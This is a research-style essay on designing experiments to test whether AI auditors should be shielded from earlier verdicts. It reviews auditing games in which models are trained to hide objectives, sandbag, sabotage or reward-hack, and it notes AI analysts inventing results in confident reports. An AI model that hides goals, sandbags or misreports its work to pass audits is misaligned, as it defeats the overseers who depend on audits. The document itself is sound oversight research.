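The case for shielding Heron's auditors rests on evidence from other professions and from AI models that judged short texts or pieces of code. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that randomly varied whether auditors of a whole AI system learned an earlier verdict. The closest experiments varied other information, such as transcripts or summaries of earlier tests. But researchers already have most of what they would need to test the effect of verdicts.

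### Games with planted flaws

It is hard to measure how well auditors do on a real system, because nobody knows which flaws it has. In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The usual starting point is Anthropic's game of March 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Anthropic had trained a model to exploit quirks in its reward model (an AI model that scores answers during training) and to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In one test, the copy wrote that "July has 31.0 days" because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to answers with decimals.

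*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated Anthropic's model and three found the hidden objective. The game tested auditing methods, and four teams would have been too few to test shielding. Suppose Anthropic had told two teams that the model had passed an earlier check, and those two had failed while the other two succeeded. Even if the verdict had no effect, the two successes would fall in the same group a third of the time.

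The teams also couldn't repeat the game once they knew the answer, but researchers can run AI auditors on it as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Single runs tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and an earlier verdict could make this worse by supplying one before the first test. The investigator also relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data, so an experiment on shielding would have to give every group the same tools.

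#### Games that include clean models

Researchers can't measure false alarms if every model in an auditing game is flawed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models and asked which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, though two of the harmless models had distracting habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. After 160 person-hours, the team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three harmless models. It was confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was sandbagging.

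The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%, but left its estimates for two of the harmless models at 92% and 95%. The auditors could have been sticking to their own first verdict on those two, though they had also run out of time to train one of them.

A game at Anthropic came closer to a staged evaluation. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An AI auditor tested all five and wrote reports, and a human researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict on each. The AI auditor's overall reports flagged only one saboteur, so the researcher began with something like a false assurance about the other two. The researcher still classified all five correctly by reading the individual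 transcripts that the AI auditor had scored as most worrying. This is encouraging for auditors who inherit raw evidence along with a verdict, but the game tested only one researcher, and the saboteurs did not try to hide.

### What happened when auditors inherited earlier results

AuditBench, a collection built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted flaws, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

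One set included results from Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a third scores them. The investigator could read summaries and scores for 50 earlier conversations with the model it was auditing. It found the planted flaw in 30.9% of audits, compared with 35.5% without the summaries. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri.

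The summaries helped the investigator find some flaws but made it less likely to find others. With them, it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. The overall gap is therefore less convincing than the drop in questioning, which is the best available sign that auditors of a whole system may search less when they inherit someone else's results. However, the inherited results in this case were findings and scores for single conversations, not a pass or fail verdict.

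Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave AI auditors transcripts of the audited model's earlier benchmark runs and told them how many showed the behaviour in question. For reward hacking, in which a model cheats to complete a task, the auditors also received the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark. With one pairing of auditor and model, this material raised the average score for cheating from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, but the abstract alone produced most of the increase. With a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts had no clear effect.

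An experiment on verdicts could make the same mistake if only the informed auditors received a description of the earlier check. The experiment should also use several AI models as auditors, because they may respond differently to earlier results. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI models that look for errors in benchmarks. Summaries of earlier runs raised the share of known errors that Gemini 3.0 Flash found from 45.8% to 66.7%, but some other models gained nothing or did slightly worse.

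### Designing the missing experiment

Researchers could take a few dozen flawed models from a collection such as AuditBench and add an equal number of clean ones. The clean models would need to be trained to have harmless quirks, or auditors could pick out the flawed ones by signs of extra training. Each auditor would receive one model and a short note describing an earlier quick check. The notes would be identical except for the last line, which would be "pass", "fail" or "result withheld".

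The auditors would have to know that some models were clean. Sheshadri and colleagues told their investigator to identify the planted behaviour and asked for ten guesses at the end, which would guarantee a false alarm on a clean model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) told its auditors only that the model might contain a hidden behaviour, which would suit this test better. Auditors in the shielding test could finish by giving the probability that the model is flawed and naming at most one flaw.

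| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Flaws found | Share of flawed models for which the auditor names the planted flaw |
| False alarms | Share of clean models that the auditor fails |
| Search effort | Number of questions asked, range of subjects tested, and when the auditor stops |
| Movement towards the verdict | Difference in estimated risk between auditors of the same model who saw a pass, a fail or neither |

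Auditors should be free to stop at any point up to a fixed limit. The AuditBench investigator had to keep working until it had written 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), so a reassuring verdict could not have shortened its audits. If an AI model scores the final reports, the researchers should first delete any mention of the earlier verdict, because it might sway the scorer too. They should also check the work behind each report, because in pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports about results they had invented.

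#### Random verdicts and informative ones

Researchers could decide each earlier verdict by coin toss. This would show whether seeing a pass influences auditors, but it would be a poor test of whether they audit better without seeing the verdict, because real evaluations are usually more accurate than a coin toss.

Instead, they could give the verdicts the error rates of Heron's quick check. In each audit, the software would have a 30% chance of issuing a pass if the model is flawed and a 90% chance if it is clean, and would otherwise issue a fail. The auditors would know these rates. A pass would then be real evidence that a model is clean, but it would still be random which audits of a given flawed model began with a false pass.

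This design would also answer Collins's objection that people are often right to follow good advice, because the researchers could calculate how much an earlier verdict should change the auditors' estimates. An auditor whose own evidence leaves a 50% chance of a flaw should lower that estimate to 25% after a pass and raise it to about 88% after a fail. If such auditors estimated 10% after a pass, they would be overreacting to the verdict.

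Informed auditors might be more accurate than shielded ones even if they overreact to the verdict, because they have more evidence. But the board has the verdict in either case, so the researchers should combine each shielded auditor's estimate with the verdict before comparing it with an informed auditor's. For example, a shielded estimate of 60% would become 33% after a pass. Shielding would have helped the board if these combined estimates were more accurate than the informed ones. Another group of auditors could record a judgment and then see the verdict, which would test the delayed disclosure proposed for Heron.

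### How many audits would it take?

Suppose that auditors find 70% of planted flaws without a verdict and 50% after a false pass. The usual formula for the number of audits needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the answer is 93 audits per group. Smaller effects require many more.

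| Flaws found without a verdict | Flaws found after a false pass | Audits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 93 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,377 |

An experiment with three groups and equal numbers of flawed and clean models would need 6 × 93 = 558 audits. It would need more if the verdicts were informative, because only 30% of the flawed models given a verdict would pass, so it would take about 310 audits of these models to produce 93 false assurances. Either number is feasible for AI auditors, since Sheshadri and colleagues' design called for more than 11,600 audits.

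The formula assumes that the audits are independent, but repeated audits of one model are not. Without the Petri summaries, the AuditBench investigator found one flaw in 60 of 64 audits and another in only 17. If the researchers ran all 93 audits on one model, they would learn little about any other. They should spread the audits over many flaws and test every model under every condition, so that no group gets more of the easy models.

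#### Human auditors

Pairing the audits in this way can also reduce the number needed. Suppose two auditors examine each flawed model, one shielded and one who has seen a false pass. If only the shielded auditor finds the flaw in 25% of pairs, and only the other auditor finds it in 5%, the detection rate is still 20 percentage points lower for auditors who saw the false pass. Detecting that difference would take 57 pairs, or 114 audits instead of 186.

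Even 114 audits would be a lot for human teams. Taylor's team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, 114 would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

Shorter human audits are more practical. The researcher in Treutlein's game spent an average of 24 minutes on each model, because an AI auditor had already produced the transcripts. Twenty people working at that speed could each review ten flawed and ten clean models in eight hours, giving 200 audits of flawed models. Each person would see verdicts for half the models, with the halves swapped between people. This would test how a verdict affects people who read transcripts, but not how it affects people who design their own attacks over several weeks.

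AI auditors can't fully stand in for those people. According to Anthropic, they lose track of long investigations in ways a human wouldn't. They also have no careers to protect, so they may not share a human auditor's fear of contradicting a respected colleague. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The experiment would still answer the question for AI auditors, which already do much of the auditing.

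### Records from real audits

Evaluators could study human teams by pooling their ordinary audits. If ten organisations each completed ten audits a year and tossed a coin each time to decide whether to delay showing auditors the earlier verdict, they would have 186 audits in just under two years. They could compare search effort and changes of mind fairly soon, but comparing missed flaws would take longer because nobody knows at first which systems are flawed. Companies could speed this up by occasionally submitting a model with a planted flaw, as the Houston laboratory did with fake cases.

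Pooling works only if everyone keeps the same records. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) already asks what documentation auditors received, including previous evaluation results. To study shielding, researchers would need to know:

- which version of the system the auditors tested, with what settings and on what dates
- which earlier verdicts, findings and evidence each auditor had seen, including informally, and when
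- whether chance, a fixed policy or the auditors themselves decided what they saw
- each auditor's estimate of the risk before and after seeing the verdict
- the tests they ran, the time and computing they used, and why they stopped
- which of their findings were already in the earlier report
- any flaws that came to light later, and how

Researchers can't count missed flaws as easily as breast screening programmes count missed cancers, because an AI system may be changed or withdrawn too soon. During the thirteen-month fairness audit described in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers retired two of the audited models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name. If a flaw appears in Heron a year after the audit, researchers can count it as missed only if they can show that the version the auditors tested already had it. The company would have to keep a copy of that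 version.
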